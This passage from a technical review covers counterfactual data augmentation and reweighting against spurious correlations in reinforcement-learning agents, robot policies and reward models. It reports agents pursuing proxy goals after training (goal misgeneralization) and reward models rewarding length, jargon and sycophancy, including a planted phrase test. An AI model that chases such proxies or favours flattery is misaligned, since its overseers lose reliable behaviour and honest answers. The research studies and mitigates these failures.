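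Wrong labels are harder to notice. When Howard and colleagues checked 50 of their more closely matched rewrites, only about half had changed sentiment. The data still improved accuracy, but the researchers decided not to use it as a test set. In images, the correct label may be unclear even to the person checking. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), CFKD, which adds counterfactual images to the training data, gave the best average accuracy across groups on six of nine datasets. On one version of Camelyon17, a set of tissue images that may contain tumours, it did no better than the uncorrected model and worse than every other method. According to the study, nobody knows what a given counterfactual should look like or what its true class would be. An editor can see that a repainted gull is still a gull, but no patient's diagnosis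 can confirm the label of an altered tissue image.

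## Recombining experience into counterfactual data for reinforcement learning

Counterfactual experience for a reinforcement-learning agent is harder to make than a counterfactual photograph. An editor can make a counterfactual photograph of a gull by replacing only the background. Agents learn from transitions, each of which records a state s, the agent's action a, the next state s′ and the reward r. If a developer moves a block in s, s′ must also be edited to be consistent with the physics, and r may change too.

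Often, though, most objects in a scene don't affect each other. In billiards any ball can eventually hit any other, but at a given instant two balls at opposite ends of the table roll independently. A developer could replace one ball's motion with motion recorded at another time and still have a physically possible transition. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (Pitis, Creager and Garg, 2020) turned this idea into an algorithm called CoDA.

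### Swapping objects between transitions

CoDA needs a state that lists objects separately, for example by the position and velocity of each block. A causal graph then has an arrow from each object, and from the action, to every object whose next state depends on it. A graph for the whole task would connect almost everything, since any two objects might touch at some point. CoDA therefore uses a local causal graph, which contains only the arrows that are active near the current state and action. Objects with no arrows between them, direct or indirect, belong to separate components. The algorithm has five steps:

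1. Draw two recorded transitions and infer the local causal graph of each.
2. Find a component that is independent of everything else in both transitions.
3. Copy the first transition, but take that component's part of s, a and s′ from the second.
4. Infer the local graph of the new state and action, and discard the transition if the swapped component would now interact with the rest.
5. Calculate the reward for the new transition.

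Suppose a robot arm has to bring two blocks, A and B, into a wide tray. In one transition, the arm pushes A into the tray while B is on the far side of the table. In another, B is already in the tray and A is elsewhere. CoDA can combine the arm, the action and block A from the first transition with block B from the second to make a new transition. If objects more than 10 cm apart count as independent, CoDA accepts the new transition when B is more than 10 cm from both A and the arm. If B is closer, the arm or A might have bumped into it, making the recorded motions wrong.

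The new transition ends with both blocks in the tray, so it should earn the reward for finishing the task. Neither original transition earned that reward, so copying the reward from either one would be a mistake.

If n transitions share the same m independent components, they give up to n^m combinations, because each component can come from any of the n transitions. When the arm and both blocks are apart, there are three components, so 100 transitions give up to 100³, or one million, combinations. If the arm is touching block A in all of them, there are only two components and at most 10,000 combinations. Step 4 rejects some of these combinations.

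The swap also assumes that each component follows the same rules in both transitions. Pitis and colleagues give the example of two rooms, one of them icy. The floor doesn't vary within either room, so a robot's movements seem independent of it, but movements recorded in one room would be wrong in the other.

### Learning from less data

In the first experiment, an agent had to move up to four bouncing shapes to fixed targets. CoDA expanded the agent's experience about eightfold, and the agent learned faster. It learned fastest when CoDA used the simulator's true causal graph, but CoDA also helped when it inferred the graph from the attention weights of a transformer trained to predict the next state. Using the same transformer to generate next states directly worked poorly, so a model can be accurate enough to show which objects interact but not accurate enough to predict where they will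 go.

The researchers then trained agents to play Pong from fixed sets of recordings. The table gives mean success. The simulator in the third column is a group of seven neural networks trained to predict the next state.

| Recorded transitions | Recordings only | With a learned simulator | One CoDA transition per real one | Three CoDA transitions per real one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 13.2 | 18.5 | 43.8 | 40.9 |
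| 50,000 | 22.8 | 36.6 | 66.6 | 64.4 |
| 100,000 | 63.0 | 66.4 | 77.8 | 82.7 |
| 250,000 | 78.2 | 77.9 | 85.0 | 87.8 |

Adding CoDA data helped about as much as doubling the real data. Five CoDA transitions per real one did slightly worse than three, which Pitis and colleagues attribute to the change in the data's distribution. CoDA recombines only objects that aren't interacting, so collisions become rarer in the enlarged dataset. The researchers also tested CoDA on two simulated robot tasks, pushing a block and sliding two pucks onto targets, using the 10 cm rule instead of a learned graph. The agent needed about half as much experience as without CoDA.

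### Objects that share an influence

CoDA cannot separate two boxes while a robot is moving both with one hook, because the hook's arrows lead to both boxes and put everything in a single component. *MoCoDA* (Pitis, Creager and colleagues, 2022) handles such cases by predicting the next state with a learned model instead of copying it from a recording. The model predicts each box only from its parents, the things that influence it. If h is the hook's state and b₁ and b₂ are the boxes' states, the first box's next state depends on h and b₁, and the second's depends on h and b₂. The model can therefore make good predictions for a combination of h, b₁ and b₂ that never occurred, provided it has trained on enough examples of the pairs (h, b₁) and (h, b₂).

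MoCoDA also lets the developer choose which states to generate. The basic version keeps the recorded distribution of each parent set and makes everything else as random as possible. Leaving out the action, this gives

$$p(h, b_1, b_2) = p(h)\, p(b_1 \mid h)\, p(b_2 \mid h)$$

which removes any correlation between the boxes that the hook's position does not account for. Rare states remain a problem. If each box is near the edge of the table in 5% of recordings regardless of the hook, both are there in only 0.25% of the generated states. A variant called MoCoDA-U evens out such imbalances, and MoCoDA-P concentrates on states that the developer expects to matter for the task.

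Pitis and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that had to sweep two boxes to the same side of a table. In every recording, the robot swept one box and left the other near the middle. An agent trained on these recordings with TD3-BC, an algorithm for learning from fixed datasets, succeeded 0.7% of the time. MoCoDA raised this to 38.7% and MoCoDA-P to 84.0%. When the model predicted each object from all the others instead of only from its parents, the scores were 29.3% and 26.0%, so MoCoDA-P's larger gain depended on restricting the model to parents. MoCoDA-P also relied on the developers' knowledge that the positions of both boxes mattered.

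### Swapping only what the action does not influence

These experiments mainly measured whether agents could learn from less data or reach unfamiliar states. Armengol Urpí, Bagatella and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, deliberately put spurious correlations into the training data. Their method, CAIAC, does not infer the whole causal graph. It estimates only how strongly the action A influences the next state S′ of each object j:

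$$C^j(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\Big[ D_{KL}\big( P(S'_j \mid s, a)\; \|\; P(S'_j \mid s) \big) \Big]$$

This score measures how much knowing the action changes the prediction for the object, averaged over the actions of the policy π. If the score is at or below a threshold, CAIAC may replace the object with the same object from another transition, as long as the action did not influence it there either.

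CAIAC assumes that objects rarely influence each other, and it omits CoDA's final check. The researchers accept that a small fraction of the new transitions will be impossible. The assumption suits a kitchen, where a kettle rarely affects a cabinet, better than it suits a table of sliding pucks. Two pucks can collide after the robot has let go of both, and CAIAC would still treat each as swappable.

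In the first kitchen experiment, a sliding cabinet was open in every demonstration of opening the microwave and closed in every demonstration of moving the kettle. The researchers tested the robot on opening the microwave with the cabinet closed. It failed without augmentation and succeeded about 20% of the time with CoDA. With CAIAC, it did as well as it did on the kettle task, whose test conditions matched the demonstrations.

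They also trained on a larger set of demonstrations and tested each task with other objects in random states. The success rate for the kettle was 81% with CAIAC, 18% with CoDA and 7% without augmentation. For the microwave, the rates were 75%, 7% and 1%. On the other four tasks, CAIAC's success rate never exceeded 14%. Armengol Urpí and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations did not show how to do these tasks from the robot's starting posture, and that new combinations of objects cannot make up for this.

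CoDA did badly here because the transformer's attention weights gave a wrong causal graph, in which the action had little influence even on the robot itself. In *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Chuck, Feng and colleagues (2025) proposed a more direct test, in which one object interacts with another if the second would probably have moved differently without the first. They trained a model on recordings with different sets of objects and compared its predictions with and without each object. They used the results to select useful experience, not to swap objects, and this made learning up to four times as efficient. The test could supply CoDA's graph, but its effect on the swaps is unknown.

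### Which proxies the swaps can break

Recombination breaks a correlation between two parts of the state if each part varies somewhere in the data. The kitchen cabinet was open in some demonstrations and closed in others, so CAIAC could pair both positions with the microwave task. If a goal object is in the same corner in every recording, it will also be there in every recombined transition. Recombination would therefore not have helped the CoinRun agent, because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. Its developers would have needed new levels with the coin in other places.

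It must also be possible to recompute the reward for the new examples. Suppose a robot earns a reward for reaching a block that always lies near a lamp, though both move between recordings. The recorded rewards fit "reach the block" and "go to the lamp" equally well. CoDA can put the block and the lamp in different corners, and a program that measures the robot's distance from the block will then reward the right behaviour. But a reward network trained on the original recordings may have learned to recognize the lamp. It would reward the robot for going to the lamp even when the block is elsewhere, so data that had been ambiguous would now favour going to the lamp.

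The CoDA experiments with bouncing shapes used the true reward function. For Pong, the researchers trained a network to predict the reward from the same recordings, and the results were good. However, the reward in Pong depends only on whether the ball has passed a paddle, and the researchers had not planted a proxy, so the experiment did not test the risk. Reward models for language models carry the same risk.

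Cao, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, swap only the parts of the state that appear not to affect the reward, so the reward should stay the same. Their method outperformed existing ones on 39 simulated control tasks. But it learns from the recordings which parts affect the reward. In the example above, the lamp predicts the reward as well as the block does, so the method could mistake the lamp for a cause and not swap it.

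Another recent method generates the reward along with the rest of the transition. In *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control*, Pham, Hussing and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model on 14 of 64 tasks, each a different combination of object, obstacle and objective for one robot arm, and used it to generate data for the other 50. To keep errors from accumulating, they trained a policy on each generated dataset and tested it in the benchmark's simulator. They added the data to the model's training set only if the policy's success rate exceeded a threshold, initially 80%. After four rounds, average success on the held-out tasks was about 55%. The developer still needs a reliable way to judge success, but applies it to the trained policy instead of to every generated transition.

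### Robots that imitate demonstrations

A robot that learns by imitation needs no reward, but the demonstrator's action must still be correct after the swap. *RoCoDA* (Ameperosa, Collins and colleagues, 2024) divides each demonstration into phases at the points where the gripper opens or closes, and swaps objects only between recordings of the same phase. On a three-block stacking task, adding these swaps to other augmentations raised the success rate from 58.7% to 69.3%, while on two other tasks the gain was about two points. In a separate stacking test, the swaps raised success from 10% to 30% with 200 demonstrations but did not help with 100 or fewer.

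Robots that learn from camera images can come to rely on the viewpoint instead of the instruction. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, fine-tuned π0, a large pretrained robot policy, on one instruction filmed from one viewpoint and a second instruction filmed from another. When they swapped the viewpoints, the robot often carried out the wrong instruction and succeeded only 20% of the time. Adding a generated version of each image from the other viewpoint raised success to 55%. Success reached 75% when they recorded a third object from both viewpoints. Varying the viewpoint was not enough by itself. In a simulation with another model, giving each of ten tasks its own viewpoint reduced success on new combinations of task and viewpoint to zero.

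*Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) changes the instruction instead of the image. It pairs a recorded scene with an instruction for an undemonstrated combination of skills, and takes the target movement from a recording of the required skill.

Recorded outcomes can mislead a robot if the demonstrator had information the robot lacks. Huang, Bo and Zhang (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, describe a windy corridor beside a pool of lava. An expert who can sense the wind steps forward only when it is safe, so every recorded step forward succeeds. A robot that cannot sense the wind would learn from these recordings that stepping forward is always safe. Swapping objects between the recordings cannot correct this error, because none of them shows a step forward when the wind made it dangerous.

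The recordings set limits on the true risk. If the expert steps forward 60% of the time and waits otherwise, stepping forward regardless of the wind is safe at least 60% of the time. We don't know what would have happened the other 40% of the time. Huang, Bo and Zhang therefore train the robot on pessimistic predictions that are still consistent with the recordings. This substantially raised its success rate in tasks of this kind.

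## How often the proxy must fail in the training of game agents and robots

The CoinRun agent needed some training levels in which the coin was not at the right-hand end. The number needed depends partly on how much reward an agent loses by following the proxy.

### The cost of ignoring rare exceptions

Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, and the proxy goal leads to worse behaviour than the intended goal in a share α of the training levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call these distinguishing levels. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly still gets the best possible return in all the others, so

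$$\max_{\pi} V(\pi) - V(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) \;\le\; \alpha$$

where V is the average return over the training levels. If α is 1%, learning the intended goal can raise the average return by at most 0.01. An agent that still dies in 5% of levels could gain up to five times as much by learning to avoid enemies.

If α is zero, the reward doesn't favour the intended goal, and the outcome depends on what the network learns most easily. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time, although "go to the line" fitted its training equally well.

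### Moving the coin

In CoinRun experiments first released in 2021, Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents, each with the coin placed randomly in a different share of the levels, from 0% to 20%. They then tested each agent on levels where the coin was always placed randomly, and counted how often it missed the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this failure, and larger shares reduced it further.

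The failure rate should be compared with a baseline, because an agent that ignores the coin often runs into it by accident. In a follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always at the end got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 new levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the paper suggests that the first agent's small lead may only reflect more skill at avoiding monsters and lava. On these figures, an agent that ignores a moved coin misses the reward less than half the time. Moving the coin in 2% of levels would therefore lower such an agent's average reward by less than 1%, yet moving it that often was enough to change what Langosco and colleagues' agents learned.

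The new positions don't have to cover the whole level. Shah and colleagues placed the coin at random within the last 20% of each training level, and the agent then learned to find it anywhere. But in a maze with cheese near the upper right corner as the reward, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the cheese's position over quite a large region before the agent stopped using the corner as a proxy. This difference may arise because an agent that goes to the corner first and then looks around loses little time if the cheese is nearby.

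### Average return and worst-case regret

Standard reinforcement learning maximizes average return, which gives rare levels little weight. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare this with minimizing the worst regret. The regret of a policy π in a level θ is the gap between its return and the best possible return there:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

They prove one theorem about each objective. Both theorems allow for imperfect training, which finds a policy whose value is within a small distance ε of the best value of its objective.

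The first theorem covers average return. If α is no larger than ε, some policy meets the training standard but pursues the proxy goal perfectly after deployment. If pursuing the proxy can reduce return by more than C in each distinguishing level, and β is the share of such levels in deployment, the policy's average return there is more than βC below the best possible. With α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, C = 0.9 and β = 1, a policy can look almost perfect in training and fall more than 0.9 short of the best possible average return in deployment. The theorem does not show that training will find such a policy.

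According to the second theorem, a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best average return in deployment, whatever the mix of levels. This is because a policy that can see which level it is in could in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε in every level, and therefore on average over any mix of them. This holds however rare the distinguishing levels were in training, as long as the method can find them and the reward is correct there.

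Minimizing the worst regret resembles group DRO, with levels instead of groups and regret instead of loss. Using regret keeps training from focusing on levels that no policy can solve, such as a maze with the cheese walled off. Training that concentrated on the lowest returns would give these levels all the weight, but their regret is zero because no policy could do better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that maximizing the worst-case return can permit goal misgeneralization when some levels offer little return to any policy.

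### Where the practical methods failed

The researchers tested both objectives in three simulated mazes. In the first two, a mouse had to reach cheese. The proxy was the top left corner in one maze and a dish that usually held the cheese in the other. In the third, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so it made sense to collect every key. The distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so collecting every key wasted time.

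To avoid goal misgeneralization, standard training needed about 10% of levels to distinguish the proxy from the true goal in the corner and key tasks, but only about 1% in the dish task. A fixed corner may be easier to learn as a goal than cheese, but a dish is not. The 2% that Langosco and colleagues reported for CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold, and they didn't test smaller shares.

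The simplest regret-based method, prioritized level replay, estimates the policy's regret on randomly drawn levels, stores those with the highest estimates and trains on them. This is a form of reweighting, since it makes rare levels come up more often without creating new ones. In the corner task, every regret-based method succeeded with 1% distinguishing levels, while standard training needed 10%. The most advanced method also trained on altered copies of stored levels and used exact regret values. It succeeded in all three tasks at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 0.001%.

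With less advanced methods, goal misgeneralization returned when distinguishing levels became too rare. Replay has nothing to amplify when α is zero because it can't store a level it has never drawn.

Regret was also hard to estimate, because it requires knowing the best possible return. The practical estimator instead used the highest return seen so far in each level. In levels with few chests, the agent seldom got a high return by chance, so the estimated regret could stay low even when the policy did badly. With this estimator, the regret-based methods did not favour the distinguishing levels in the key task, and one of them did worse than standard training. Calculating the best return exactly gave much better results, but required writing a program for each maze task.

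Agents may also go through several stages of training with different goals. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers know little about how a sequence of stages affects the final behaviour, and compares agents from over 100 training pipelines in more than 250 unfamiliar environments.

### Robots that ignore their instructions

Vision-language-action models are robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They usually learn by imitating demonstrations, and a version of the rarity argument applies to them too. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, point out that if the scene almost determines the instruction, a policy that ignores the instruction has nearly the same training loss. For an image v, an instruction ℓ and an action a, the best achievable loss rises by

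$$I(a;\ell \mid v) \;\le\; H(\ell \mid v)$$

where I is the information that the instruction adds about the action, and H is the uncertainty about the instruction after seeing the image. With two possible instructions and a scene that identifies the right one 99% of the time, the increase is at most 0.056 nats, compared with up to 0.69 if the scene revealed nothing.

Ordinary tests can miss the problem because they repeat the pairings in the training data. In *LangForce* (2026), a policy trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of trials across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them. Xu, Zhu and colleagues used a harder test that moved objects around or asked for a different object in the same scene, and two well-known policies, OpenVLA and π0, never succeeded on it.

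Xing and colleagues trace the problem to how researchers assemble robot datasets. Open X-Embodiment contains over a million recordings, but they come from many separate collections, each with its own rooms, cameras and tasks. When told to put a spoon on a towel, three policies trained on the dataset consistently tried to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different collection.

To measure diversity within a collection, the researchers took the first image of each recording, converted it to a feature vector of length 1, and compared random pairs x and x′:

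$$S_{\text{diversity}} = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-t\|x-x'\|^2}\big]}$$

The constant t sets how close two images must be to count as similar. Disparity is the same measure for pairs from different collections, and the degree of fragmentation is disparity divided by diversity. The 27 collections in the study were much less diverse than ordinary image datasets and barely overlapped.

They also calculated how strongly the viewpoint and the task are linked, on a scale from 0 to 1. For two equally large collections with no viewpoints or tasks in common, the link is

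$$\frac{2\, I(\text{task};\text{viewpoint})}{H(\text{task})+H(\text{viewpoint})} = \frac{4}{C+4}$$

where C adds up the entropies, in bits, of the tasks and viewpoints within each collection. With one task and one viewpoint per collection, C is 0 and the link is 1. With four equally common tasks and four viewpoints in each, C is 8 and the link is one third. However, the viewpoint still reveals which collection a recording came from, so it provides the same one bit of information about the task as before. The measure falls only because the total entropy rises, which does not by itself show that the viewpoint has become a less useful proxy.

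Overlap between collections does reduce that information. In Xing and colleagues' experiment with a real robot and two viewpoints, the original recordings had a link of 1. If the third object, which they filmed from both viewpoints, makes up half of the recordings from each, the link falls to 0.4, and the policy has to use the instruction to know which object to handle. Adding these recordings lowered the robot's tendency to follow the viewpoint from 0.6 to 0 on a scale from 0 to 1, although they contained neither of the combinations used in the test. Generating each image from the other viewpoint instead lowered it to 0.15. Digitally swapping the target objects between scenes also made the robot follow instructions better.

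In simulation, all three models tested relied less on the viewpoint when each collection covered a wider range of viewpoints or when the two collections' ranges were closer together. The models stopped following the viewpoint before they learned to carry out the right task, so a model can make some progress while its success rate stays low.

### New instructions for old scenes

Another remedy is to pair the same scene with several instructions that require different actions. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to suggest what else the robot could have done at certain points in a recording. For example, a robot that turned right towards a hallway might have turned left towards a door. A simpler policy trained on commands such as "turn left" then supplies the movements. The new examples contain counterfactual instructions and actions, but no new images.

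This roughly doubled the success rate of a wheeled robot, and of a robot arm with distracting objects on its table. Without distractors, ordinary training worked about as well for the arm. This is expected from the rarity argument, because the arm could then tell from the scene what to do. Human judges found only about 70% of the counterfactual labels fully accurate, so the method can tolerate many errors.

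Training on varied images may not be enough unless it also uses them to separate the task from its surroundings. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) train an encoder to represent a recording the same way even when its viewpoint, background or image quality changes. The robot policy then learns to predict this representation of the near future as well as the next actions. In tests with altered images, it succeeded 69.1% of the time, compared with 38.2% for a policy trained on the same varied images without the encoder. On a real robot with swapped viewpoints, success rose from 29.7% to 80.2%, and the robot never carried out the task associated with the viewpoint.

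### Scrubbing visual cues

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, leave the data unchanged and make the visual cue harder to use. During training, an extra classifier tries to identify the task from the policy's visual features. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$$

where w is a weight to tune. The classifier learns to lower the second term, but the procedure reverses the sign of its gradient before passing it to the visual part of the policy. That part therefore changes in ways that make the task harder to identify.

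The researchers tested this "task scrubbing" on two simulated tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint, and then swapped the viewpoints. The table gives percentages without and with scrubbing, averaged over three training runs.

| Policy | Success with swapped viewpoints | Attempts at the task the viewpoint suggests | Success with original viewpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10 → 73 | 0 → 0 | 62 → 74 |
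| MiniVLA | 0 → 26 | 100 → 0 | 50 → 44 |
| π0 | 0 → 48 | 99 → 0 | 70 → 69 |
| π0.5 | 0 → 28 | 100 → 28 | 66 → 45 |

The policies differed greatly before scrubbing even though they trained on the same data, so the share of exceptions cannot be the only factor. Scrubbing failed in one of the three runs with π0.5, where the policy still followed the viewpoint about 90% of the time. On a real robot, a variant of SmolVLA had to place a cup on the left or right, with the cup's colour and the background as cues. When Gerigk and colleagues swapped the cues, the policy always followed the cues without scrubbing and the instruction with scrubbing.

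Scrubbing does not remove the cue from the policy's visual features, since new classifiers trained afterwards could still identify the task from them. The researchers think these features keep changing during training, which makes the instruction a more reliable guide to the right action.

The method needs task labels but no label for the cue. It may still be hard to use against cues that nobody has identified, because the researchers chose w for each policy partly by its success on the swapped combinations, and a developer can only build such a test after identifying the cue. The researchers have not found a reliable way to choose w from the original combinations alone. They also tested only pairs of tasks. With many tasks, the objects in view may legitimately help a robot work out what an instruction means, and scrubbing could make that information harder to use.

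## Counterfactual preference pairs and reweighting for reward models

Reward models learn from preference pairs, each with two responses to the same prompt and a label showing which is better. As with classifiers, developers can add counterfactual examples to this data or rebalance it.

### How a proxy enters the reward

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, which converts the scores of two responses to the same prompt into the probability that people prefer the first:

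$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Training adjusts the reward r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With y_w as the preferred response and y_l as the rejected one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

A reward model can lower this loss by rewarding any feature that is more common in preferred responses. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM* that if the longer response is preferred in 80% of pairs, a model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens. Suppose the reward is only a bonus b for the longer response. The loss is lowest at b = ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39, where it is 0.50, compared with 0.69 with no bonus. A model that also judged quality would keep part of the bonus if length helped it predict labels that its quality estimate got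 wrong.

Real datasets are less skewed. In the 700,000 pairs that Liu and colleagues used, the preferred response was longer about 60% of the time. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a widely used preference dataset. When only one response was structured, for example as a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

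The researchers then measured how strongly length, structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness affect preference models' choices. For each feature, a language model rewrote responses to exaggerate it, then rewrote the results to remove it. Because both versions are rewrites, comparing them reduces the effect of any traces that rewriting leaves. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, the models chose the exaggerated version more than 60% of the time, and their choices differed from the human majority's in about 40% of cases. The features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices but −0.12 with people's.

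The skew in the training data did not predict where the reward models would go wrong. Structure had a larger skew than jargon, but the models disagreed with people on it only about 15% of the time, because people also liked structured responses. They disagreed with people on jargon more than 50% of the time.

### Responses borrowed from other prompts

Liu and colleagues' method, RRM (robust reward model), targets features that do not depend on the prompt, such as length, formatting and stock phrases. For each prompt, the developer takes its two responses and borrows two more from each of two other prompts, chosen at random. Six responses make 15 pairs, of which one is the original. Simple rules label the other 14:

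- In eight pairs, only one response belongs to the prompt. That response wins, even if annotators rejected it in the original pair.
- In six pairs, neither response belongs to the prompt, and the label is a tie.

Each response wins under its own prompt and loses under others, so features such as length are distributed about equally between winners and losers in the eight new pairs. If the longer response wins 80% of the original pairs, it wins only about 53% of the nine pairs per prompt that have a winner. The ties also discourage a length bonus, because it would give two irrelevant responses of different lengths different scores.

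Many of the new pairs are too easy to be useful, so Liu and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model and ran it on a random half of them. They kept the pairs for which the model's predicted probability was off by at least 0.2, about 1.7 million out of 4.9 million.

RRM raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs, from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on difficult chat questions and from 78.5% to 83.9% on safety, but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. The researchers suggest that spurious features matter less in mathematics and code.

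They also used each reward model to label pairs for training a policy. The policy's responses averaged 1,723 characters with RRM, compared with 2,416 with the ordinary model. RRM also raised the policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 33.5% to 52.5%. Without the ties, the win rate was 51.7%, so the ties contributed little. In another test, they added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred responses in the training data. When each reward model was used to pick the best of 8 or 64 responses, RRM was less likely than the ordinary model to pick one with the phrase.

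Liu and colleagues argue formally that the added pairs remove the influence of such features. But a reward model could learn to check relevance first and prefer the longer response only when both are relevant. That rule fits all 14 new pairs and still relies on length in the original pairs, which resemble those the model will score in use. The shorter responses suggest that RRM did not simply learn this rule.

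The method does not address sycophancy, because whether a response agrees with the user depends on the prompt. A response that endorses the user's opinion no longer does so when it is paired with an unrelated question.

### Rewrites that exaggerate a named bias

Bharadwaj and colleagues try to correct one named bias at a time. They select pairs in which neither response shows the bias, then have GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response so that it strongly shows the bias. If the bias is toward jargon, for example, GPT-4o might change a sentence about healthy blood pressure into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". They label the original preferred response as better than the rewritten one and fine-tune the reward model on these new pairs, mixed with ordinary examples.

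The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often the models and people favoured the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. RewardBench scores barely changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

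The design of the pairs helps explain these increases. The exaggerated feature appears only in the losing response, so the reward model learns to penalize it rather than ignore it. This helps when the model overvalues the feature. However, the original reward models favoured structured responses about as often as people did, and sycophantic responses less often than people did, so a penalty moved them further from human judgments. A developer therefore has to name the bias, or find it with an automatic search, and check that the reward model overvalues the feature.

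Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, use more tightly controlled pairs to correct length bias. Suppose a reward model prefers a long response A to a shorter response B. A language model rewrites A several times at about the length of B, and B at about the length of A, keeping the content of each the same. If more than half of the comparisons with these versions reverse the preference, the researchers attribute the original preference to length. They then train the reward model to prefer B to the shortened A. They also train it to prefer A to a version of the same length with worse content, so it still learns to judge quality. The corrected labels come from the reward model's own choices at equal length, so the method assumes these choices reflect quality.

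### Crome and its list of causal attributes

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, edit the features that should affect the reward. Their method, Crome, has four steps:

1. A language model lists the attributes that determine the quality of an answer, such as accuracy and relevance. The paper calls these causal attributes.
2. The language model changes one attribute at a time, improving a weak answer or degrading a good one. The better version wins.
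3. The developer places pairs of original and rewritten answers under an unrelated question and labels them as ties.
4. The developer keeps the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or uncertain, and trains on them together with the original data.

If Δ is the difference in reward between two answers, with the winner first where there is one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\text{preferences}} \log \sigma(\Delta) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_{\text{ties}} \big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

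The second sum is smallest when tied answers get equal rewards, and the researchers set its weight, λ, to 1. The published formula has an extra minus sign in this term, which would favour unequal rewards.

The paper reports accuracy gains over RRM of up to 5.4 percentage points on RewardBench and 13.2 on its safety part. The table, which gives accuracy in per cent, shows similar margins for one type of reward model, built on Gemma-2-9B.

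| Training | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 | 81.2 |
| RRM | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 | 82.5 |
| Crome | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 | 87.8 |

Srivastava and colleagues tested six combinations of base model and reward-model type. Crome beat RRM on safety and reasoning in all six, but did worse on chat in five and on difficult chat in three. RRM's results depended on the training data. It lowered safety accuracy and raised reasoning accuracy in these tests, but had done the opposite in the original experiment.

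On reWordBench, which changes the wording or adds irrelevant text without altering the meaning, Crome beat RRM on 21 of 23 types of change. Accuracy fell from its RewardBench level by 19.8% for Crome and 21.5% for RRM, so much of Crome's lead comes from higher accuracy on unaltered text rather than lower sensitivity to the changes.

Srivastava and colleagues emphasize that Crome needs no list of spurious features. This is true of the procedure, since the tied pairs discourage reliance on any difference between two answers, even one nobody has named. But Crome does need a list of causal attributes, and the language model that supplies it may be biased. If that model treats a supportive tone as a sign of quality, its rewrites could teach the reward model to favour flattery. The tied pairs would not correct this because, like RRM's, they do not discourage sycophancy.

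Improving a causal attribute can also change a spurious one. A clearer or more complete answer is often longer, so the pairs from step 2 may themselves link length to quality. Step 3 reuses those pairs as ties partly for this reason, but a reward model could still learn to favour length when the question is relevant and ignore it otherwise. The paper's theoretical guarantee is that the error grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious attributes. This guarantee assumes that causal attributes do not affect spurious ones, although the paper acknowledges elsewhere that they can.

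Crome's lead over RRM also depended on the language model. With Gemma-3-27B in place of Gemini 2.0 Flash, the average lead fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points, and Crome did worse than RRM on difficult chat. Srivastava and colleagues take the remaining lead as evidence that the method does more than transfer the language model's knowledge. That is reasonable, but the smaller lead suggests that the quality of the list and the rewrites also matters.

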